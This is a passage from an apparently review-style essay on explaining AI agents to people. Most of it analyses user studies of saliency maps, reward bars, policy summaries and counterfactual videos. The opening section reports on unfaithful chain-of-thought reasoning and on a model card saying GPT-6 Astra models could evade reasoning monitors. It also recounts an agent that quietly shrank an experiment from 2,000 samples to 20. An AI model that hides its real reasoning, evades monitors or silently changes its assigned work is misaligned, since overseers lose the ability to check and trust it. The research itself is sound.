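They then asked other language models to find these steps from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that the measurement uncertainty allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on solutions with right answers. Solutions with wrong answers may be easier because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer. The judges were models rather than people, but their results suggest that the difficulty comes from more than human inexperience with reasoning text. The text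 may contain too little information about which steps mattered.

A step with no advantage may still be necessary. If a model always performs a certain calculation, writing it down doesn't change the expected answer, but deleting it might. The removal test and the advantage measure can therefore give different results for the same step, so anyone who claims that a step "mattered" should specify which one they used.

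Du and colleagues also found signs of a prompt-to-answer shortcut. They gave a small reasoning model 100 moral questions, with and without a suggested answer in the prompt. Adding the suggestion reduced the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%, and raised the model's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%. In most responses to prompts with a suggestion, the answer was nearly settled before the model began to write its reasons.

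### Reports on recent models

Developers also have a monitor, either a person or another program, read the reasoning text for signs that the model is misbehaving. This can work even if the text is incomplete, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade its monitors, though most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the models to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. These findings weaken the case for relying on a monitor, but they don't measure how often Astra's reasoning text is misleading in ordinary use.

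*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent review of Anthropic's safety report on that model, raises the concern that monitors of reasoning text miss any reasoning the model does not write out. The review argues that the report states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

The evidence is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other language models, but the comparison covered only one type of hint and one set of questions. The paper also argues, based on earlier work, that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

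### Finding facts in long logs

An agent that works for hours leaves a log of its reasoning text, the programs it ran, the files it opened and the results it received. Important details can be hard to find. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used such agents. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

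Finding that limit and explaining why the agent chose it are different tasks, as the table shows for an agent that trains an image classifier.

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| How long did training take? | The times in the log |
| Which file contains the final results? | The record of saved files |
| Did the agent write about another method? | Its reasoning text |
| Why did it reject that method? | New runs in which the stated reason no longer applies |

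Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, an interface designed to make facts about a run easier to find. It separates reasoning, actions and results, and shows how long each part of the run took. Eight participants each examined two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. One run involved training an image classifier, and the other involved improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, covering details such as timing, output files and errors.

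| | AgentGUI | Existing dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but a score of 50% with the dashboard contributed to the gap in accuracy. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and told participants where to find the relevant information, so the study is a small but reasonable test of looking up facts. They did not ask participants why the agent chose one action over another.

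Atlas is also meant to help with decisions. It displays a run as a tree that starts from the user's research goal. Branches show the options the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with a recorded reason for each one ruled out. Users can also arrange the run's papers, experiments and findings in tables, timelines and other views.

In Suh and colleagues' main study, 14 researchers each supplied two research questions. An agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, mostly papers. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, spending 20 minutes on each.

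Participants gave the clarity of the agent's decisions a median rating of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. With Atlas, the median workload rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. The ordinary log also recorded the rejected and postponed options, so the improvement came largely from making them easier to see.

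Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings do not show whether people judged the agent's work more accurately. In a week-long trial with six of the participants, however, the tree helped correct one factual mistake. A participant had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset.

The reasons shown beside the branches are harder to check. In the paper's example of how someone might use Atlas, the agent's recorded reason for ruling out a line of research is that the available literature leaves the question underspecified. That may be why the agent ruled it out, or it may be a plausible reason that had little to do with the choice. A user could test this by restarting the agent from that point several times with a more precise question. If the agent kept ruling out the same line of research,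 the recorded reason would be at best part of the explanation.

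## Combining cues

Every kind of cue leaves some question open, so designers often show two together. Suppose a saliency map of the cleaning robot's starting position highlights a vase. A robot that avoids vases would produce that map, but so would a robot that receives no penalty for breaking them and uses the vase only as a landmark to find the dirt. A reward bar of -1.0 for the vase under "right" distinguishes the two robots, because the one with no penalty would have a bar of zero.

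The map can also correct a misreading of the bar. The robot that has only learned to start by going up may expect to lose 1.0 by going right whether or not a vase is there. Its bar looks just like that of a robot that responds to vases, but its map is dark where the vase stands.

| What the robot has learned | Vase on the map | Vase bar for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a vase that it detects | Bright | -1.0 |
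| To use the vase as a landmark, with no penalty for breaking it | Bright | 0 |
| To expect a loss on its right in every room | Dark | -1.0 |

As with clips, a second cue helps only if the remaining explanations predict different things for it. A viewer who has watched the robot go around the vase can already rule out a robot with no penalty, which would have gone straight through. If the bar only rules out that same explanation, it takes time to read and adds nothing. The viewer also has to read both cues correctly, and people in experiments often don't.

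### Saliency maps with reward bars

Anderson and colleagues tested this pair of cues on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course in AI. Four groups of about 30 saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. A large enemy fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank.

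Participants followed the agent through 14 decisions. Each time, they saw the game map, predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing the agent's choice and the cues for it. The cues could therefore improve predictions only by teaching participants something they could apply to later decisions.

The bars split the value of each target into six sources of reward. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the program also computed five maps for each bar and for the total, covering properties such as an object's health and whether it was a friend or an enemy. With four targets, there were up to 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 maps to read for one decision.

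At the end, participants described how the agent worked. A description earned 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Finer points raised the score slightly, and errors lowered it slightly. People who saw both cues scored significantly higher than the control group, who saw neither, but people who saw only one cue did not.

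This result is weaker evidence for combining cues than it first appears. Anderson and colleagues report no direct comparison between people who saw both cues and people who saw only the bars. When they compared the two groups that saw bars with the two that didn't, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars may have produced most or all of the improvement.

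The content of the descriptions supports the same conclusion. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars. All eight people who noticed a fault that the researchers call paranoia had also seen bars. The agent expected penalties for attacking allies, even though it attacked them only when it had no other option. This fault came from its training method, SARSA, which learns the value of the agent's behaviour including its random exploratory moves. Some of those moves hit allies, and the expected penalties remained after the exploration stopped.

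Of the 15 participants who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. This is only weak evidence that maps helped people notice the change, because half of all participants saw maps, and a split at least this favourable to maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Predictions gave the combination no general advantage, and nobody's accuracy improved with practice. The results depended on the decision:

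| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people without cues predicted correctly |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both cues did worst and people without cues did best |
| 4, 10 and 12 | Every group scored at or below the chance level of 25% |

Having both cues misled some participants about one decision and helped others with another. At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without cues gave that reason, while one with both cues tried to rank the agent's health, the friend-or-enemy status of each object and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. At decision 10, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only bars got this wrong, but some people with both cues got it right by combining the expected reward with the maps, which showed the agent attending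 to health.

The combination also took more time than its parts would suggest. If T is the average time a group spent on a decision, then at every one of the 14 decisions

T(both) > T(neither) + [T(maps) − T(neither)] + [T(bars) − T(neither)]

The right-hand side already includes time for reading each cue and answering the questions about it, so people may have spent the extra time working out how the maps and the bars fitted together. People with both cues ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

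The longer account adds results from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, effort and frustration. The combination produced disproportionately high loads. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the useful effort of learning what an explanation contains from the wasted effort of searching for the relevant part. The six ratings don't separate the two, so some of the load may reflect people thinking harder about the agent. But the poor predictions at decisions 6, 9 and 11 suggest that the effort did not always help.

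### Saliency maps with policy summaries

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added saliency maps, rather than bars, to clips. They trained three Pacman agents. One earned the game's usual points, another earned reward only for eating power pills, and the third also lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They recruited 133 people online and showed each person five short clips per agent. Half the participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other half saw clips drawn at random from play. In each group, about half saw the clips with a saliency map overlaid in green.

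The agents had nine possible actions, some of which did the same thing, so their lowest Q-values were often meaningless. Huber and colleagues therefore measured importance as the gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions.

Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. The table gives the object scores, summed over the three agents, and the share of comparisons that participants got right, where chance is 50%.

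| Clips | Saliency map | Object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing the clips well significantly improved both measures when there were no maps, but only the object score when maps were shown. Adding maps did not significantly improve either measure. On random clips, maps roughly halved the object score, but the tests were designed to detect only improvement. The reported p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.035, so the maps may have misled people.

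The scoring offers another explanation, because Huber and colleagues decided which objects were correct largely from what each agent earned reward for. An agent rewarded for power pills may still choose its moves mostly from the area around Pacman, and the maps suggested that these agents did. A viewer who read such a map accurately might leave out the power pills and lose marks. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may not attend to their goals as a person would. They found that maps helped people see that the agents relied on Pacman's surroundings, while well-chosen clips helped people identify the agents' goals.

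Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their object choices mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer of the reasons they gave when comparing agents did. The maps also moved with the video, which made them hard to follow. In pilot studies, some people thought widely spread highlighting meant that an agent was thoughtful, but it came from an agent that had not yet learned what mattered.

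Saliency maps showed the most promise in the written descriptions of strategies. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without them, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). To describe a strategy, people must say how an agent uses an object, which is closer to what a saliency map shows than a list of the agent's favourite objects is.

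### Showing the path not taken

COViz, short for Counterfactual Outcome Visualization, adds to a clip the path that the agent would have followed after a different action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, describe the procedure:

1. At each state in a simulated run, the program finds the agent's best and second-best actions.
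2. It forces the agent to take the second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more moves and records the path.
3. It returns the simulation to the original state and lets the agent continue with its best action.
4. It shows both paths in one video, with a red shape for the alternative.

For the cleaning robot's first move, the video would show the robot going up and around the vase while a red copy went right and broke it. The viewer can see that the robot avoided breaking the vase, but needs the reward bar to see how much breaking it would have reduced the robot's reward.

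COViz can also choose which moments to show. It ranks each state by how far apart the two paths end up in the agent's own estimate of future reward:

Im(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

Here s_p is the state the agent reaches a fixed number of moves after its chosen action, and s_q is the state it reaches after the alternative. This measure leaves out rewards collected on the way. After three moves, the cleaning robot is above the dirt if it went up, with an expected future reward of 1.31, and next to the exit if it went right, with an expected future reward of 1.00. The importance is 0.31, which doesn't reflect the broken vase because the robot has already received the penalty. Leaving out earlier rewards matters less in a task where an accident ends the run, since a crashed agent can't collect any future reward.

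Amitai and colleagues tested COViz with three agents that drove on a simulated motorway. The rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane differed in size between agents. Participants saw four moments per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of display. In the second, 49 people each saw three kinds, a different one for each agent.

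| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not shown |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either cue alone in both studies. Both single cues scored below 50%, which would be chance if participants had only two options. But Amitai and colleagues say that the single cues beat guessing, so participants could probably also answer that the agent was indifferent, which would make chance 33%.

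In the first study, COViz added 11 percentage points to the score for clips alone, and reward bars added 14. The combination scored 64%, eight points above the 56% expected from adding the two gains, though the paper doesn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. In the second study, everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have raised their scores on it, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result.

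The displays may also have differed in their bars. As the paper describes them, the bars shown alone covered only the chosen action, while those shown with the video also covered the alternative. If so, some of the advantage of the combined display may have come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the video. A group that saw both sets without the video would settle this.

Amitai and colleagues also repeated the study with moments drawn at random from the agents' driving. When a moment happened to be informative, every display helped and none was significantly better than the others. When the moment was uninformative, participants did better than chance only with the combination. The second cue therefore seems to have been most useful when the first gave little information. Even so, 53% of participants in the second study ranked the combination last of the three displays,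 and one called it "too confusing for me".

### Policy summaries with reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a different result with much the same driving task. Three of its four driving agents had the same reward settings as the agents in the COViz studies. It includes one study on the motorway, with 127 people, and another on Pacman, with 159. Participants saw moments chosen either by a version of HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars, and ranked each agent's preferences.

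Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pacman, and only when there were no bars. People who saw bars with HIGHLIGHTS did no better overall than people who saw bars with randomly chosen moments.

The researchers suggest that combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS with bars judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars on random moments, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. For the Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS were correct 30% of the time without bars and 31% with them, so this agent is poor evidence that people needed both cues.

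Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. People without bars watched videos, while people with bars saw still images, because the bars change from moment to moment. The combined group therefore did not see the movement that a policy summary normally shows. In Pacman, the researchers also worked out each agent's true preferences partly from its Q-values, which the bars display, so someone who read off the tallest bar had a good chance of matching the official answer.

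### Why the results differ

Redundancy is a good explanation for why the two sets of driving studies disagree. Choosing better moments gives a viewer better bars to read, but no new kind of evidence about each moment. If the bars already reveal an agent's preferences at ordinary moments, choosing better moments adds little. COViz also shows what happens after each action, which bars alone can't show.

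Saliency maps may have done so little for the Pacman clips because the information they added had little bearing on the questions. To choose the better player, a viewer needs to know how well each agent avoids ghosts and collects points, and knowing which pixels affect an agent's output is little help in judging either. Redundancy cannot explain the result, since a map contains information that no clip shows.

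The type of task matters even when the people and the cues stay the same. In the strategy game, people who saw both cues wrote better descriptions than the control group but made worse predictions at three decisions. For the descriptions, people had to give general principles, one of which was nearly explicit in the bars, since the researchers introduced them as the agent's prediction of its future score. For the predictions, people had to weigh those principles against one another in a new situation, without seeing the cues.

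Limited attention is the natural explanation for the long times and the timeouts in the strategy game, and it may be why so few people used the moving maps in Pacman. But two cues aren't always too many. People did well with the combined COViz display, which also included a video, perhaps because each moment came with one video and one chart instead of dozens of maps. None of these experiments changed the amount of material while keeping the useful information the same. A new experiment could do this by giving some participants reward bars alone and others the same bars beside a display irrelevant to the decision. If the second group did worse, the extra load would explain the difference. If both groups did equally well, then when a useful second cue fails to help, the more likely reason would be that it is redundant or hard to read.

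Studies with small samples could miss real benefits. With 30 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change to a display. The lack of a significant benefit from maps in Pacman therefore doesn't show that the maps didn't help. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the COViz result, because two separate samples showed an effect of almost the same size.

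Huber et al. and Amitai et al. both suggest reducing the load by letting people control how much they see. Huber et al. would show a policy summary first and add saliency maps, with explanatory text, on request. They have not yet tested this design, and it depends on people recognising when they need another cue. Someone who takes the bar of -1.0 as proof that the cleaning robot responds to the vase has no reason to open the saliency map that would show it does not.

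## Accuracy, confidence and preference

Designers need to know how often people read a cue correctly, and whether people are more confident when they are right. Few papers report either. Towers and colleagues note that the 2024 version of Milani and colleagues' survey found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers (22%). The share was slightly higher in the 2022 version.

### What each kind of test measures

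Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its actionability, which they define as its ability to affect or change human behaviour. Ratings cannot measure this, and they may shift with the wording of a question or the mix of people who answer it. However, an explanation that leads people to make a mistake also meets this definition, because it changes their behaviour. The tests Gyevnar and Towers propose for people who debug agents mostly avoid this problem by comparing people's answers with a correct one.

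Those tests and others in use measure different things, and a viewer can often pass one while understanding very little.

| Test | Question about the cleaning robot | An easy way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it go up or right? | Choose what a person would do, or find the answer in the cue |
| Goal | Did it earn reward for cleaning, or only for leaving? | Rule out the other options on one obvious feature |
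| Ranking | Which of two robots would you want in your room? | Count the broken vases |
| Finding faults | In which situations does it choose badly? | Name a fault so broad that it includes the real one |

The sentence "The robot will move up" would score perfectly on the first test but no better than chance on the second, because the robot that gets no reward for dirt also starts by moving up. Results for saliency maps also depend on the test. SARFA maps helped chess players solve puzzles, but people who used them to name the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent scored below chance. The games and participants also differed, so the choice of test may not explain the whole difference.

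A viewer can also give a correct answer while holding a false belief. In a goal test, a viewer who said the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the coin would get full marks.

Fault-finding tests come closest to what a developer does, but some are harder than others. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked people, before and after they saw explanations, which of two agents had a malfunction and what it was. People could answer "can't tell", which reduces lucky guesses. Amitai and colleagues required people to identify the exact situation that triggered the fault. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. Its main hypothesis was that explanations would help people recognise the causes of an agent's failures,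 and it treated satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes.

*XRL-Bench* (2024) uses "objective" in a second sense, for measures that involve no people, such as fidelity, or how well an explanation matches the agent. The paper warns that relying too much on human judgement may reward persuasive explanations. That is a fair objection to ratings, but a computed score cannot show whether people read the explanation correctly, so a cue needs both computed measures and tests with people.

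Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation. A plain sentence stating the agent's next action could serve as that baseline, since it doesn't explain how the agent decides.

### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers and colleagues trained one deep Q-network for each of four goals:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
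| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | -0.5 for each time step alive |

One hundred people recruited online answered four questions with each of the four cues, in random order. The questions used 20 game screens, and each screen appeared with cues from all four agents. Someone who judged by the screen alone would therefore score 25% on average, the same as by guessing.

People named the right goal 53.0% of the time with clips from the agent's training, 34.9% with forecasts of its rewards, 28.7% with text stating its next action, and 22.5% with SARFA saliency maps.

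With clips, people did best on the agent that ate pills and ghosts, at 69.3%, and worst on the agent that ate dots, at 40.5%. For the dot-eating agent, people chose pills and ghosts in 46 answers and dots in only 41. The two strategies overlap, since an agent that clears the maze of dots runs over energy pills on the way. For the agent that was trying to lose a life, people answered correctly 45 times, chose survival 21 times, and chose pills and ghosts 28 times, perhaps because a short clip of Ms. Pacman approaching a ghost can look like a hunt.

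With reward forecasts, people recognised the agent trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time and scored close to chance on the other three. Only that agent ever expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. The timing of expected rewards was also informative, since an agent rewarded for survival should expect a steady gain at every step, while one rewarded for pills and ghosts should expect occasional gains. Most people evidently did not connect these patterns to what each agent was rewarded for, which requires some idea of what a reward is.

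The action text produced one high score, 46.5% for the survival agent. But people chose "survive" for 36% of the questions with this cue across all agents. That habit alone would produce a score of 36% on the survival agent, so it accounts for about half of the apparent success. People chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 15% of the time. When the cue gave them little information, they seem to have relied on their prior beliefs about sensible goals.

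With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal:

| Actual goal | Most popular answer with saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. The maps also don't show whether an agent is chasing a bright ghost or fleeing it. Still, if everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time, so the table is weak evidence that people consistently misread the maps. The clearest case is the agent trying to lose a life, where 37 answers named dots and 25 named the next most popular option.

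### How far the scores rise above guessing

Each cue received 400 answers. If every answer were an independent guess with a 25% chance of being right, the standard error of the score would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. Guessers would then score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of such studies. Clips are far above that range and reward forecasts are also above it, while action text and saliency maps are inside it.

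This simple test treats the 400 answers as independent, but they came from 100 people who each answered four questions. Someone who misunderstands a cue may get all four wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, where each person got either all four right or all four wrong, the sample would be equivalent to 100 independent answers and the standard error would be 4.3 points. Forecast accuracy would still be 2.3 standard errors above chance.

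With clips, 9 people got nothing right and 44 got at least three right. Independent answers at the same overall accuracy would give about 5 and 36, so some people were evidently better at reading clips than others. With forecasts, 13 people got nothing right and 9 got at least three right, compared with an expected 18 and 13, so there is no sign that a few skilled or confused readers accounted for the result.

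The evidence for forecasts depends more on the easy goal, in which the agent tries to lose a life. Without that goal, accuracy with forecasts falls to about 30% on some 300 answers, less than two standard errors above the 25% expected by chance. This is why Towers and colleagues conclude that only clips beat guessing across all the goals, although the overall score for forecasts is well above 25%. A different set of goals, with two negative reward functions or none, could have changed that score substantially.

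There was no condition without an explanation, but the action text can serve as the baseline instead. Forecasts scored 6.2 points higher than the action text, again slightly less than two standard errors of the difference, while clips scored 24 points higher. The advantage of clips is therefore secure for these agents. But each goal had only one trained agent, so adding participants could not show whether another agent trained on the same rewards would be as easy to recognise.

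Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, so better instructions might raise the scores. The study asked only four questions per cue, and they would either ask five or six or show each person fewer cues with more questions per cue. They checked comprehension at the start but did not check later whether people were still paying attention. The agents also made some moves that looked poor even to someone who knew their goals, and longer training with a stronger algorithm might remove this source of confusion.

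### Confidence without accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table combines the top two levels, "confident" and "very confident", using the counts that Towers and colleagues report.

| Cue | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 271 | 57% | 46% |
| Reward forecasts | 180 | 37% | 34% |
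| Action text | 220 | 28% | 30% |
| Saliency maps | 188 | 24% | 22% |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with clips. With the other three cues, people gave 588 confident answers, of which 29% were right.

When people were "very confident" about the action text, they were right 20.8% of the time (10 of 48 answers). Guessing would produce 12 correct answers, so their answers were about as accurate as guessing. Towers and colleagues write that accuracy with this cue fell at each step up in confidence, but the figures for the three middle levels are almost identical, and the high figure for the lowest level comes from nine answers.

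The scale does not define "confident", so a participant may have meant only that one option seemed more likely than the other three. In that sense, someone with a 37% chance of being right could reasonably feel confident. Confidence is harder to justify for the action text and the saliency maps, where confident participants did about as well as random guessing would.

People's overall ratings of how well each cue helped them understand the agent's goal were no better a guide to accuracy. They gave clips an average of 3.56 out of 5 and action text 3.50, although they were right nearly twice as often with clips. They rated reward forecasts lowest, at 3.01, but were second most accurate with them. A designer relying on these ratings would have chosen action text over reward forecasts.

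Response time was also a poor indicator of accuracy. Correct and incorrect answers took about the same time with every cue except the action text, where correct answers took longer. Towers and colleagues suppose that people used the extra time to imagine how the move might serve each goal. Across participants, the correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.325.

*ACTER* (2024) reports a similar gap in a task about preventing crashes. One group learned from explanations that showed which earlier action the agent could have changed and what it should have done instead. The other group's explanations showed only which action to change. Both groups then examined new crashes without help and had to find the one change that would have prevented each. The first group succeeded 42.59% of the time and the second 42.22%, but the first group was significantly more confident (p = 0.0342).

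Accuracy can also increase when confidence does not, as it did with HIGHLIGHTS summaries. This mismatch is less harmful than overconfidence. An underconfident viewer may waste time on more checks, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that people with strong incorrect beliefs may end up worse off than people who saw no explanation.

### Liked formats and useful formats

Arguments about whether to explain agents in pictures or in words often rely on what people say they prefer. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers questions such as "Why not take this other action?" with coloured paths through the conditions that led to each choice. Ten computer science graduate students used this interface and a version that answered in text, and all ten preferred the pictures. The lowest rating for the pictures on ease of understanding was above the highest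 rating for the text.

Nobody checked whether the students understood the explanations correctly. The students said when they thought they understood an explanation, then rated it, so the recorded times also depend on their own judgment of whether they had understood. Several students gave up on the text altogether, which makes the times for the two versions hard to compare.

The text was also a weak comparison because it listed every condition under which the agent would take an action, while the pictures showed only the three most common sets of conditions. Students could also consult the other panels of PolicyExplainer, so their preference may have been for shorter answers or more context as much as for pictures.

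One of the study's examples would have made a good test. A robot that could carry two boxes had learned to pick one up only when it was carrying nothing. The students explored this robot freely and said that the interface helped them make sense of it. The researchers knew the rule, so they could have asked each student what the robot would do when it reached a second box while already carrying one.

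In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) tested how well 116 people understood a rescue mission carried out by a team of robots. Participants learned about the mission either from an animation or from a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. They answered questions such as which robots had to work together to remove an obstacle, getting an average of 1.8 out of 2 right with charts and 0.9 with animations.

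Their ratings barely reflected this difference. Charts scored significantly higher only for completeness, and animations had slightly higher averages for understanding, reliability and trust. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed watching the robots move. The chart listed each robot's tasks, so people could look them up instead of having to notice and remember them. The reported statistics appear to treat every answer as independent, which is also a problem in the goal study, but an accuracy gap this large would remain significant under a much stricter test.

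In a second comparison, between texts from two programs, people preferred the text that let them answer more questions correctly. One program filtered out irrelevant conditions and stated which robots had to cooperate. People answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered text and 2.3 with the unfiltered text, and they rated the filtered text higher on all seven qualities. People can apparently tell when a text lacks the information they need or makes it hard to find, but they seem less able to notice what they missed in an animation that was easy to watch.

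*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of formats. A simulated car on a motorway chose its actions by following a small decision tree, a diagram in which each answer to a yes-or-no question leads to another question or to an action. The 231 participants saw this policy as the tree, a paragraph of text, simplified text with clearer layout, or a short computer program. All four versions described exactly what the car did, so differences in faithfulness cannot explain the results.

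Participants watched four short videos and predicted the car's next few actions, then repeated the task with an explanation. The researchers scored the change with a formula that takes account of confidence:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the subscripts a and b stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question. An explanation that only makes someone more confident in the same wrong answer lowers their score.

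People with the tree made about 1.3 more correct predictions out of four than people with the simplified text, after adjusting for their earlier answers, and also did better on the weighted score. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a preference for language in general, which goes further than their results, because the other text was not rated significantly more useful than the tree. People did not find the tree significantly harder to use than either text, and the format made no significant difference to trust.

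The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so most of the people behind the tree's overall lead had little or none. This probably means that the tree helped inexperienced people less, not that the text helped them more. Opinions of the agent also depended on things unrelated to the explanation. People who first saw the car crash had a worse attitude to the explainable agent than people who saw it finish safely, but they predicted its actions equally well.

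### Giving people a procedure

The same cue can produce different results depending on how people use it. Researchers at Oregon State University found this when they asked people to look for bad reasoning in an agent that played a strategy game and planned by searching a tree of possible moves. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* that a person might find a flaw in one step of the tree even when the whole tree is too complex to understand. For example, the agent's network might predict that a damaged base will recover when the game has no way to repair one.

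At first, participants explored the tree however they liked. According to AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), their success varied widely, which suggested to Alan Fern, one of the researchers, that people needed a structured process. The group adapted the military's after-action review, in which units work out what happened on a mission and why. In After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), the user goes through the agent's decisions one at a time, noting what happened, why it might have happened and what should change.

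*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), a first, qualitative study of AAR/AI, found both strengths and weaknesses in the process. In a later comparison by the same group, people who followed AAR/AI found the agent's reasoning flaws with significantly better precision and recall than people who did not. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the person reports. A reviewer who called everything a flaw would have perfect recall but poor precision, so an improvement in both means that people did not simply report more problems.

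In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues argue that users need to know where an agent's faults lie, because an overall score does not show in which situations they should rely on the agent. A structured review suits that aim, and in it users make specific judgements that researchers can mark as right or wrong, instead of giving a general impression.

The planning agent was a favourable case because its tree contained the steps that led to its choice. A deep Q-network provides no such steps, so a reviewer with only clips or saliency maps would have to use their own mental model to infer why it acted as it did.
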